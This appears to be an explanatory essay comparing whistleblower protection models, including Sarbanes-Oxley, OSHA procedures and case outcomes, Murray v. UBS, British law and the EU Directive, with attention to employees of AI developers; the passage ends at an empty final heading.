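# Models of Whistleblower Protection: Bans on Retaliation, Private Lawsuits and Cash Rewards Compared

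## What whistleblower laws try to change

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Employees often see a fraud or a safety defect long before any regulator does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. Legislatures try to change that in three main ways. Antiretaliation statutes forbid employers to punish people for reporting and give victims a remedy. Private lawsuits let the insider take the employer to court. Rewards pay the insider a share of the money the government collects from the wrongdoer.

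Lawmakers created these designs for fields such as securities, railways and government contracting. Companies that develop advanced AI became a new case in 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

### The starting point: employment at will

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will". Unless a contract provides otherwise, the employer can dismiss them for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", as Muhl's *The employment-at-will doctrine* (2001) puts it. The rule dates from the second half of the nineteenth century, when courts assumed that the two sides bargained as equals and that employers should therefore be as free to fire as workers were to quit. Montana is the only state with a different default, according to Justia's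 *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, and mostly executives have the leverage to negotiate better terms. Many workers do not know that they can be dismissed without cause, which Open Casebook's *The At-Will Rule and Its Exceptions* attributes partly to employers rarely firing people who perform well.

Judges have softened the at-will rule. In 1959 a California court heard the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters union. When a legislative committee investigating corruption in the union called him to testify, the union told him to lie. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. The court allowed his claim, reasoning that an employer should not be able to use dismissal to defeat the state's law against perjury. Most states now recognise some version of this "public-policy exception". Muhl counted 43 in October 2000, and *Whistleblower protections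 for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives 44.

State courts disagree about how far the exception reaches. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court protected Ray Palmateer, who had told the police about a coworker's suspected crimes, although no statute required or invited him to do so. Two years later Wisconsin's highest court read the exception much more narrowly, ruling that "praiseworthy" conduct alone did not entitle an employee to protection. An insider deciding whether to speak has to guess which kind of court will hear the case. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* favors statutes because even a lawyer often cannot say in advance whether the judge-made protection will apply.

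Technology companies commonly require staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing the company's confidential information. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but signing one still deters people from reporting. One AI employee whom Wilson and colleagues quote knew of no government channel for reports and believed that using one would have breached the agreements. Since 2016, however, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

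### The insider's decision as a sum

Economists treat the decision to report as a comparison of expected gains and losses. In *Whistle Blowing*, a formal model of the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, an insider comes forward whenever the expected recovery exceeds the expected cost of litigation. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, adds the personal cost of reporting and the chance that a true report goes nowhere. With the legal remedy included, the insider reports if

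p × (V + B) > q × (C − r × R)

Here p is the chance that someone acts on the report, V is how much the insider values having the problem fixed, and B is any reward. On the other side, q is the chance of retaliation and C is the harm it would do the insider. The insider has probability r of winning a legal remedy, and R is the value of that remedy, discounted for the years of waiting.

A hypothetical example shows how the terms interact. An engineer would lose $1 million if her employer retaliated, and she puts the chance of that at one half, so her expected loss is $500,000. If the employer does retaliate, an antiretaliation statute gives her an even chance of recovering the full $1 million, but the delay makes that worth only $800,000 to her today. The statute therefore cuts her expected loss to $300,000. A reward of 10 percent of a $20 million penalty, with a one in ten chance that her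 report leads to the penalty, is worth another $200,000. She is still $100,000 short. She gains V, the value she places on fixing the problem, only if the report succeeds, so she will come forward only if V is more than $1 million. If a better-staffed agency doubled the chance of success, the reward would be worth $400,000, and she would report even if she placed no value on fixing the problem.

Whether employees expect to be heard also matters. *Blowing the Whistle*, a US government report comparing surveys of federal employees from 1992 and 2010, indicates that employees are more likely to tell management about wrongdoing when they believe management wants to know and will deal with it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, an advocacy guide for legislators, go further and call the expectation that nothing will happen the primary deterrent to reporting. They want agencies to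 acknowledge reports and give substantive feedback by fixed deadlines, and to have people available who understand the technology.

Employers can retaliate in ways other than dismissal. *A Right to Warn* (Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja, 2025) distinguishes between firing an employee, withholding a benefit such as company shares, and suing over disclosed secrets. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, adds drawn-out internal investigations and defamation suits, which most whistleblower laws do not cover.

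Two features of AI companies raise C. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. A remedy that replaced only salary would therefore miss roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. They think courts would probably count lost equity, but few employees would want to risk that much money without being sure. Many AI workers also depend on their employer for a visa, and someone who loses the right to stay in the country will struggle to pursue a case there.

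Delay can take away most of a remedy's value. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing, filed a retaliation complaint under the aviation whistleblower law. Wilson and colleagues report that the federal investigation took nearly four years and that another three passed before lawyers took his deposition. He killed himself before the case was resolved.

The terms of the sum may not be independent. *The incentives matrix* (2010), a set of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees, found that in some cases offering money led to less reporting. One explanation is that a payment can crowd out the moral motive, so that a rise in B lowers V. Kapur's *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009) likewise concludes that the best policy depends on what one thinks motivates whistleblowers.

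### Which terms each design changes

An antiretaliation statute changes the right-hand side of the sum. It raises r and R, and lowers q if employers take the threat seriously, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to act on the warning itself. Much depends on the burden of proof. Under the contributing-factor standard, a worker need only show that the report played some part in the punishment, and the employer must then justify it. The 2009 economic stimulus law, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026), used this standard. A worker could make the case by showing that the official knew of the report, or that the punishment followed soon after it. The employer then needed "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

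Private lawsuits are harder to classify because "private right of action" has two meanings. One is a worker's right to sue over their own punishment, which belongs with the antiretaliation statutes and mainly affects r and the delay built into R. Under the federal anti-money-laundering law, for instance, a worker complains first to the Labor Department but may sue in federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

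The phrase can also mean a right to sue over the wrongdoing. The classic form is the qui tam lawsuit, in which a private person, called the relator, sues a wrongdoer on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the recovery. Under the False Claims Act, the relator files the complaint under seal, and the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. This raises p, since the case can go ahead even if an agency isn't interested, and the share of the recovery adds a B. The government can still have the case dismissed over the relator's objection, after the relator has had the chance of a hearing.

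A bounty is a cash award from a public body for information that leads to a penalty. It adds B without giving the insider control of the case, and the insider gets nothing if the agency does not act. Givati's model implies that rewards should rise with how much the insider stands to lose and with the risk that a true report fails. A young employee at a start-up, with a career to lose, would need a larger reward than a car worker near retirement. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, agree that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, but they combine these with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. Actual award rules do not follow this logic closely. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, to weigh how much the whistleblower's information and help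 contributed to the case. The statute's list of factors does not include what the whistleblower lost by reporting.

Many laws combine the designs, and the False Claims Act and Dodd-Frank both do.

| | False Claims Act | Dodd-Frank Act (securities) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Suit over one's own punishment | Within 3 years; reinstatement and double back pay | Within 6 years, or 3 from learning the facts, and never after 10; reinstatement and double back pay |
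| Suit over the wrongdoing | Yes, on the government's behalf | Not in the whistleblower section |
| Payment | 15–25% of the proceeds if the government takes the case, 25–30% if it declines; less in some cases | 10–30% of what the SEC collects, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

Dodd-Frank also affects q directly by making it harder for employers to know whom to punish. An insider can report and claim an award anonymously through a lawyer, and the SEC must, with some exceptions, keep the person's identity secret.

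### Five questions for any whistleblower law

The Ombuds' fact sheet shows that federal laws differ widely, often only because of their age. Five questions cover most of the differences.

1. Whom does the law cover? Nearly all such laws protect employees. Some add applicants, interns or volunteers. Ganz and Koch would also cover outside firms that test AI models, whose staff may see a danger without being on the developer's payroll.
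2. What may they report? A law may list violations, dangers or both. Most do not require the reporter to be right. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects someone who had good grounds and turned out to be mistaken. Safety researchers face a further trap: reporting risks is their job, and an employer may argue that a routine work product is not whistleblowing at all.
3. To whom may they report it? The possible recipients are the employer, a government body and the public. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in AI law because they consider it unprecedented in the United States. That overstates things, since a 1980 federal law protects school employees who tell the public about asbestos in their buildings. Bullock has a better argument for stopping at the government, which is that publicity would hand a company's trade secrets to its competitors.
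4. What does the reporter get? The answer may be the old job back, lost pay, legal fees, a share of a penalty or some mixture.
5. Who enforces the law? It may be an agency, a court or, in a bad case, nobody. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation but, according to the Ombuds, gives the victim no means of seeking relief. Deadlines can have nearly the same effect: a worker has only 30 days to complain under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the general federal law on workplace safety.

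A report is a protected disclosure if it meets a law's conditions on what is reported, to whom and by whom. If it fails any of these conditions, the worker is usually left with employment at will or whatever protection another statute offers.

### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

What an insider may report is probably the most important of the five questions for AI. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most employees of the leading US developers, protects reports of violations of law. In an industry with detailed safety rules, most serious dangers also involve a violation, so the statute would protect most reports of them, but AI has far fewer such rules.

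Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety test reveals that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the results and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a charge that fits, but an employee who goes to the government beforehand cannot be sure that any law has been broken. They compare this uncertainty to that surrounding the file-sharing service Napster, which began in 1999. By the time the courts had settled its legality, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the courts did not resolve the law on those until 2005.

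Employees can try to report a danger as a legal violation. In a 2024 complaint about OpenAI, the argument was that a company that breaks its public safety promises has misled its investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this approach, employees of a company that made no such promises would have nothing to report.

Some legislatures have dealt with the problem by protecting reports of danger. The Institute for Law & AI cites the statute for federal employees and an Illinois law, which both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and a railway law that covers reports of a "hazardous safety or security condition". California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects reports of certain catastrophic risks, though Ganz and Koch object that it covers only the pathways to catastrophe that it lists.

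The main worry about such wording is that it invites vague alarms and leaks, which the phrase "substantial and specific" is meant to exclude. Bullock gives the example of the Google employee who believed that the company's chatbot was sentient, a claim that would not qualify. But Bullock and Arnold expect the phrase to exclude fears of highly speculative future harms as well, and some of the gravest warnings about AI concern systems that do not exist yet. It is also unclear whether the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which covers suspected violations, would protect someone who reports a lawful danger.

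A law limited to violations may not help the engineer in the example above if the conduct she reports is lawful. She would have no remedy and no penalty to share, so she would face the full expected loss of $500,000. A legislature can restore the remedy by adding a phrase to an antiretaliation statute. Restoring the reward is harder because a qui tam share or a bounty comes out of money that a wrongdoer pays, which requires that someone has broken a rule that carries a penalty.

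## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act: a ban on retaliation enforced through the US Labor Department

The weakest kind of antiretaliation statute leaves enforcement entirely to the government. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish workers for raising concerns about health and safety at work. A worker who is punished complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that regulates workplace safety.

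Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note from a law firm that advises employers, describes what happens next. An investigator asks the employer for its account, lets the worker reply and may interview witnesses. If the investigator finds no reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, OSHA dismisses the complaint, and the worker can only ask OSHA's own whistleblower directorate to review the decision. If the investigator finds cause, the file goes to the department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue. The worker has no right to bring the case herself, so she can have a good claim and still get nothing if the government's lawyers choose to spend their time on other work.

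Congress gave employees more control in section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. OSHA still investigates, but employees can demand a hearing if they lose there and can go to court if a decision takes too long.

### What happens to a complaint

Section 806 covers companies with publicly traded securities, their subsidiaries and their contractors. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. A warning that a product is dangerous qualifies only if it is also a report of one of these violations. The employee may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, whereas Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation has protected only people who report to the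 SEC since *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018).

Congress took most of the procedure from an aviation whistleblower law. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* points out the main change, which is the option of moving to federal court. A complaint goes through these stages:

1. **Filing.** The employee has 180 days from the retaliation, or from when she learned of it. Before 2010 she had 90. OSHA accepts complaints orally or in writing and requires no particular form for this law, as it confirmed in *Regulations Containing Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints* (2026).
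2. **Investigation.** OSHA hears both sides and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. The aviation law allows it 60 days.
3. **Preliminary order.** If OSHA finds cause, it orders the employer to take the employee back straight away, even if the employer contests the finding. An employer that does not want her in the building can ask to pay her without having her work, which lawyers call economic reinstatement. It cannot recover that money if it wins later, according to *Fraud Against Shareholders Whistleblower Protection*, a legal digest.
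4. **Hearing.** Either side can object within 30 days and get a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the Labor Department. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal court of appeals.
5. **Federal court.** If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee may start again in a federal district court, provided she did not cause the delay in bad faith. She can ask for a jury.

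The last option is open in most contested cases, because a final decision usually has to go through the investigator, the judge and the board, and few cases get that far in six months. Under the current text of the law, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, employees cannot waive these rights by agreement, and any clause signed before the dispute that would force them into private arbitration is void.

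### Who has to prove what

Section 806 uses the contributing-factor standard. The employee has to show that she made a protected report, that the employer knew or suspected she had, that the employer then treated her worse, and that the report contributed to this treatment. She has to show that each point is more likely true than not, while the employer needs clear and convincing evidence for its defence.

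Suppose an analyst tells her manager that the company is booking revenue too early. Six weeks later the company lays off ten people, including her, and an email shows that the manager brought up her complaint while choosing the names. She has probably made her case, even if the company really needed to cut staff. The company might respond with a sales ranking from before her complaint that already put her in the bottom ten, but she would still win if its evidence were only as strong as hers.

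An employee who wins her case is entitled to reinstatement with her old seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act double back pay, but Sarbanes-Oxley does not. Sarbanes-Oxley also made some retaliation a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a federal AI bill that borrows section 806's procedure, explains that this criminal provision is narrow. It applies only when someone has given a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, so it would not cover a report to a supervisor or to Congress.

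### The first cases

Scholars praised section 806 as one of the most protective antiretaliation laws in the world. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined how employees had fared under it. He got the records through freedom of information requests, and he and his assistants coded more than 700 case files. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors, the sample consisted of the first 470 cases, filed from August 2002 to July 2005, and all 236 administrative appeals filed up to June 2006.

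OSHA decided 361 of the 470 cases. Employees won 13 of those decisions, or 3.6 percent, and 6.5 percent of the appeals. The head of an advocacy group that had greeted the Act as a revolution was now calling it "a disaster" in an article reproduced by The Employment Law Group.

Moberly found two main reasons for the losses. OSHA and the judges read the law's conditions strictly, so many complaints failed before anyone asked why the employer had acted. Most of the complaints that got past this stage failed on causation, where the contributing-factor standard should have helped employees most. Employers won almost 90 percent of those cases, according to Compliance Week, and Moberly concluded that OSHA had tended to misapply the burden of proof. Moberly reviewed the law again in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (2012), ten years after it passed, and found that win rates were still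 low.

Lawyers for employers instead told the Center for Public Integrity (2010) that most complaints were weak or concerned "garden-variety" disagreements at work. A low win rate fits either account. A law that lets anyone complain free of charge will attract poor claims, and employers have good reason to settle the strong ones before OSHA decides them. But David Michaels, then head of OSHA, doubted that most of the claims lacked merit, according to Safety+Health's *‘We haven’t done a good job’*. The Labor Department's inspector general also found faults in the investigations, in *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010).

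Workers' success rate is somewhat higher when settlements are counted. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program*, a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, found that across all the laws OSHA then enforced, about a fifth of complaints closed in fiscal 2007 ended in the worker's favor, nearly all through settlement. The inspector general's figures for section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley and a trucking law were similar, with 21 percent of complaints settled and 2 percent found to have merit. But the settlements were "generally minimal".

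### Employees of subsidiaries and contractors

One of the strict readings excluded the many workers employed by private subsidiaries of public companies. The original wording, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), covered companies with publicly traded securities and did not mention subsidiaries. Large companies often employ most of their staff through subsidiaries whose own shares are not publicly traded. The department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, and Gitau and colleagues report that many of these failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

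Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, who wrote section 806, sent the Labor Secretary a strongly worded letter of objection after learning of Moberly's study, according to the consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry (2008). In 2010 Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to extend section 806 to any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated accounts. Correcting the omission took eight years, which was too late for most of the people whose cases had failed because of it.

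The Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds counted as public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. If section 806 protected only a public company's own staff, nobody in a position to see fraud at the funds would have been protected.

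Justice Sotomayor, one of three dissenters, warned that on this reading a babysitter could bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a public company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and put off deciding the rule's outer limits.

Section 806 therefore covers an AI developer if it has public securities or is a subsidiary of a public company. It might also cover a private developer as a contractor, but the Court left open how far that coverage extends. Gitau and colleagues think Lawson's position closely resembles that of researchers at outside organisations that test AI models.

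### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray published research on bonds for the Swiss bank UBS. He told his supervisors that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports in favour of their products. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, during a round of job cuts. He complained to the Labor Department. When it did not decide within 180 days, he took the case to federal court, where a jury found for him in 2017.

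The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, overturned the verdict in 2022. It held that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning that UBS wanted to punish him for speaking up. That rule would have greatly weakened the contributing-factor standard, since employees rarely have evidence of what a manager wanted.

In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement that employees prove retaliatory intent. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a report, even if it feels no hostility and honestly believes the employee would be happier in a job without duties under the SEC's rules. The employer can try to prove an innocent explanation at the second stage, where it carries the heavier burden of proof.

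Murray still lost his verdict. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The Supreme Court had not ruled on that instruction, and in February 2025 a divided Second Circuit panel held that it was too loose. The panel said that a report "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision". ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) explains that whistleblowing may tend to get people dismissed in general without having played any part in a particular dismissal.

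Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in again. He argued that at least ten appeals courts used the broader definition, and that the narrower one would stop employees from relying on evidence such as the employer's knowledge of the report and a dismissal soon afterwards. UBS called the difference semantic, but it cost Murray an award of $903,300 and another $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal, *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win*, 2025). In many cases, though, the two definitions would probably lead to the same verdict, because a jury that believes a report influenced a dismissal will usually also believe that it helped cause it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, so the stricter wording stands in the circuit that includes Wall Street.

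A judge ordered a complete retrial on February 19, 2026, 14 years into the dispute. Three weeks later the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026).

### The caseload today

Most complaints end much earlier than Murray's. As of May 2026, OSHA's latest published outcomes for individual laws were for fiscal 2023. That year it made 114 determinations under Sarbanes-Oxley. It found merit in 2 cases and dismissed 73. Another 17 settled, and employees took 12 to federal court and withdrew 10. The table compares OSHA's six-year totals under Sarbanes-Oxley with those under section 11(c).

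| Outcome, fiscal 2018–2023 | Section 11(c) | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 105 (0.8%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 3,443 (26.6%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 6,966 (53.8%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 2,443 (18.9%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Employee moved to federal court | No such right | 89 (11.1%) |
| All determinations | 12,957 | 803 |

The merit figures understate the number of strong complaints. According to the National Law Review, OSHA uses the label for cases the parties could not settle, so strong complaints that settle are not counted as merit cases.

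More surprisingly, a larger share of complaints settle under section 11(c), the weaker law. The figures may understate what Sarbanes-Oxley achieves, because employees with strong cases and good lawyers can take them to court and settle there, as Murray did. OSHA's table records only that these employees left the agency's process. The figures also don't show how much anyone received. Still, they provide no evidence that stronger legal rights lead to better results at the agency.

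Across the 25 laws it enforces, OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025, opened 3,352 cases and completed 3,245, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Its whistleblower staff had shrunk from 145 in 2023 to 114. OSHA set up two special teams to deal with its oldest cases, and the average age of a pending investigation fell from 187 days to 151, still two and a half times the 60 days that the aviation procedure allows.

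In the same budget request, the Trump administration proposed moving Sarbanes-Oxley and 23 other laws to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, leaving OSHA with only section 11(c). OSHA argued that the other laws had slowed its work on workplace safety. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) reported that Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, predicted the transferred cases would "rot" in an office with a fraction of the money. The figures only partly support his prediction, since the transferred laws account for about 30 percent of complaints and OSHA would give up a third of its whistleblower staff and a quarter of its whistleblower budget. But the new office would also have other duties.

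### What back pay is worth after six years

Suppose a company dismisses an analyst who earns $200,000 a year. She is out of work for a year and then finds a job that pays $140,000 a year. Six years after the dismissal, a court rules in her favour.

Back pay covers the difference between what she would have earned and what she did earn. She lost $200,000 in the first year and $60,000 in each of the next five, or $500,000 in all. Simple interest of 5 percent on each year's loss, counted from the end of that year, adds $80,000. The award is $580,000, plus her legal fees and, in principle, her old job.

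The award would not fully compensate her, although it appears to, because she needed the money earlier. If she has to borrow at 10 percent to keep up with her mortgage, an award of $580,000 in six years is worth about $327,000 to her on the day she loses her job. Her losses, discounted the same way, come to about $389,000. If she wins, the award therefore covers about 84 percent of her losses.

The chance of winning matters far more than the delay. About one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints at OSHA ends in a settlement or a finding of merit. If she had the same chance of the full award, the remedy would be worth roughly $65,000 to her when she decided whether to report, or about a sixth of what she stood to lose. The even chance of a remedy assumed for the engineer in the earlier example now looks optimistic. An AI engineer could be even less sure of recovering her full loss because, according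 to Gitau and colleagues, the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

### Too late, or cheap to start?

Critics of the Labor Department route say that the remedy comes after the damage. OSHA concedes part of this in its budget request, where it warns that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards because they fear that an investigation would take too long. A slow remedy also prolongs the burden on whistleblowers. Moberly (2007) told Congress that they bear most of the burden of a disclosure, while almost all the benefits go to other people.

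Defenders can answer that few other legal claims are so easy to begin. An employee can complain to OSHA by telephone, without a fee, a set form or a lawyer, and a public official collects the employer's account for her. This help matters a good deal to someone who has just lost her salary. She may prefer a settlement within a few months, even a small one, to a large verdict years later.

This defence applies only to the first stage. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, as it does in more than half of cases, the employee must present evidence to a judge against her former employer's lawyers. A jury trial costs far more. Murray's legal bills were nearly twice his award, so he could hardly have gone to trial for the back pay alone if the law had not made the loser pay them. A lawyer who takes such a case in the hope of a fee award has to wait as long as the client does, and may get nothing.

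Section 806 was supposed to deal with delay through preliminary reinstatement, which would put the employee back on the payroll while the case continued. But OSHA can order it only after finding merit, and it found merit nine times in six years. An employer deciding whether to dismiss someone therefore has little reason to fear a quick reinstatement order. It has more reason to fear a jury, so the right to take the case from the agency to court after 180 days is probably the most valuable part of the law.

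OSHA has no case files on employers whom that fear deterred from retaliating, so the win rate may understate the protection Section 806 provides. When an employer does retaliate, the law offers the employee fast relief only if investigators can reach a finding in about the 60 days allowed. A legislature that copies the procedure will have to pay for enough investigators to do that.

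## Britain and the European Union: broad protection with almost no rewards

In Britain, a worker whose employer punishes her for reporting wrongdoing takes her own claim to an employment tribunal, a court for workplace disputes, with no investigation like OSHA's. The European Union later required all its member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and in August 2026 that protection was extended to people who report breaches of its law on AI. Both systems protect a wider range of reports than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither offers money for most reports, although Britain pays some people who report tax fraud and price-fixing.

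### What British workers may report

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* (1998) added a set of whistleblower rules to Britain's main employment statute, the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996). It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her information tends to show one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
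- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The problem reported may be past, present or "likely" to arise. Parliament has since added sexual harassment to the list of problems covered.

The fourth item matters most for AI because it does not require anyone to have broken a law. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a company releases a model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks. An employee there could report the danger without identifying a rule the company had violated. The clause also omits the American qualifier "substantial and specific".

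British law still requires the danger to be likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the clause on legal obligations to mean more probable than not. A researcher who put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent might fail that test. She could argue that a 5 percent chance of death already puts people in danger, and the wording allows that reading.

Parliament changed two of the conditions for protection in 2013. The amended text in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (1998) now also requires a worker to reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest, a test meant to keep out purely private grievances. She no longer has to act in good faith. According to Protect's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, a worker who reports out of spite keeps her protection, but the tribunal may cut her compensation by up to 25 percent.

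### Who may hear the report

The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer.

| Recipient | What the worker needs in addition |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or someone else responsible for the problem | Nothing more |
| A legal adviser | She must be seeking legal advice |
| A regulator on an official list | Reasonable belief that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true |
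| Anyone else, such as a journalist | Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have reported to her employer or a listed regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or, if no listed regulator covers the matter, the destruction of evidence |
| Anyone, if the problem is exceptionally serious | The same belief in its truth, no motive of personal gain, and a reasonable disclosure, but no earlier report |

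An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model can tell her manager with fairly weak evidence. To go to a newspaper, she needs better evidence and a reason for not relying on the usual channels, unless the flaw is exceptionally serious. A catastrophic risk seems to qualify as exceptionally serious, but a tribunal would decide that only after she had gone to the newspaper.

The rule on personal gain stops people from selling their stories. It does not apply to rewards payable under a statute, so Parliament allowed for bounties in 1998 but created none. The Act also voids any part of a contract that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, so an NDA cannot stop her from going to a regulator or, if she meets the conditions, to the press.

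### The claim in the tribunal

Dismissing an employee is automatically unfair if her report was the main reason, however short her time in the job. Lesser punishments, such as a demotion, are easier to challenge because the report need only have had a material influence on the decision. An employee dismissed mainly for poor results and partly for her report would probably lose her unfair dismissal claim in Britain, though she could win in the United States under the contributing-factor standard.

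Compensation has no upper limit, as the financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, pointed out in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014). This matters to highly paid staff, who can lose far more than an ordinary unfair dismissal award would cover. But each side normally pays its own legal costs, even if it wins, whereas under Sarbanes-Oxley a losing employer pays the employee's.

British law deals with delay through interim relief. Within seven days of losing her job, an employee can ask the tribunal to keep her contract alive until the final hearing. After a short hearing, the judge grants the request if the employee has a "pretty good chance" of winning, which courts treat as noticeably better than even. If the employer refuses to take her back, it must keep paying her. Someone on £150,000 a year who waited two years for the final hearing would receive £300,000, and would not normally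 have to repay it if she lost.

Preliminary reinstatement under Sarbanes-Oxley serves the same purpose, but an employee gets it only after OSHA has investigated and found merit. The British version doesn't require an investigation, but its weakness is the deadline. Someone who has just lost her job has a week to find a lawyer, assemble her evidence and file, so an employee who wants this protection should prepare the application before she reports anything.

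### The EU Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* requires member states' national laws to meet minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including financial services, product safety, transport, nuclear safety, the environment, public health and data protection. Member states may also protect other reports.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no EU rule. But it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. If a law applied to models above a certain size, and a company split one model into two on paper to stay below the limit, an employee could report that even if the company had complied with the letter of the law.

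The Directive covers far more people than most American statutes. Besides employees, it protects self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former workers and the staff of suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report, and anyone who confidentially helps the whistleblower. Outside testers of AI models would generally qualify. Britain's Act is narrower. It mostly protects workers and leaves out many volunteers, job applicants and people who run their own businesses.

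Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months of the acknowledgement what they are doing about it. Member states must also designate authorities to receive reports. The authorities have the same deadlines, except that in justified cases they can take up to six months to give feedback. These deadlines address the fear that nobody will act on a report. A worker can go to an authority without telling her employer first.

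To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. If her employer then punishes her, she has to show only that she made the report and suffered a detriment. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the Directive for AI workers that the burden of proof then moves to the employer, which must prove that it had proper grounds for its action.

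This makes the first stage easier for the employee than the contributing-factor standard does. The analyst who lost her job six weeks after questioning her company's accounts would not need the email in which her manager brought up the complaint. But the second stage is easier for the employer, because the Directive does not require the "clear and convincing" evidence that American law does. The Directive's rule is probably better for an employee who has trouble showing why her employer acted, and the American rule for one whose employer has a plausible excuse.

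### When an insider may go public

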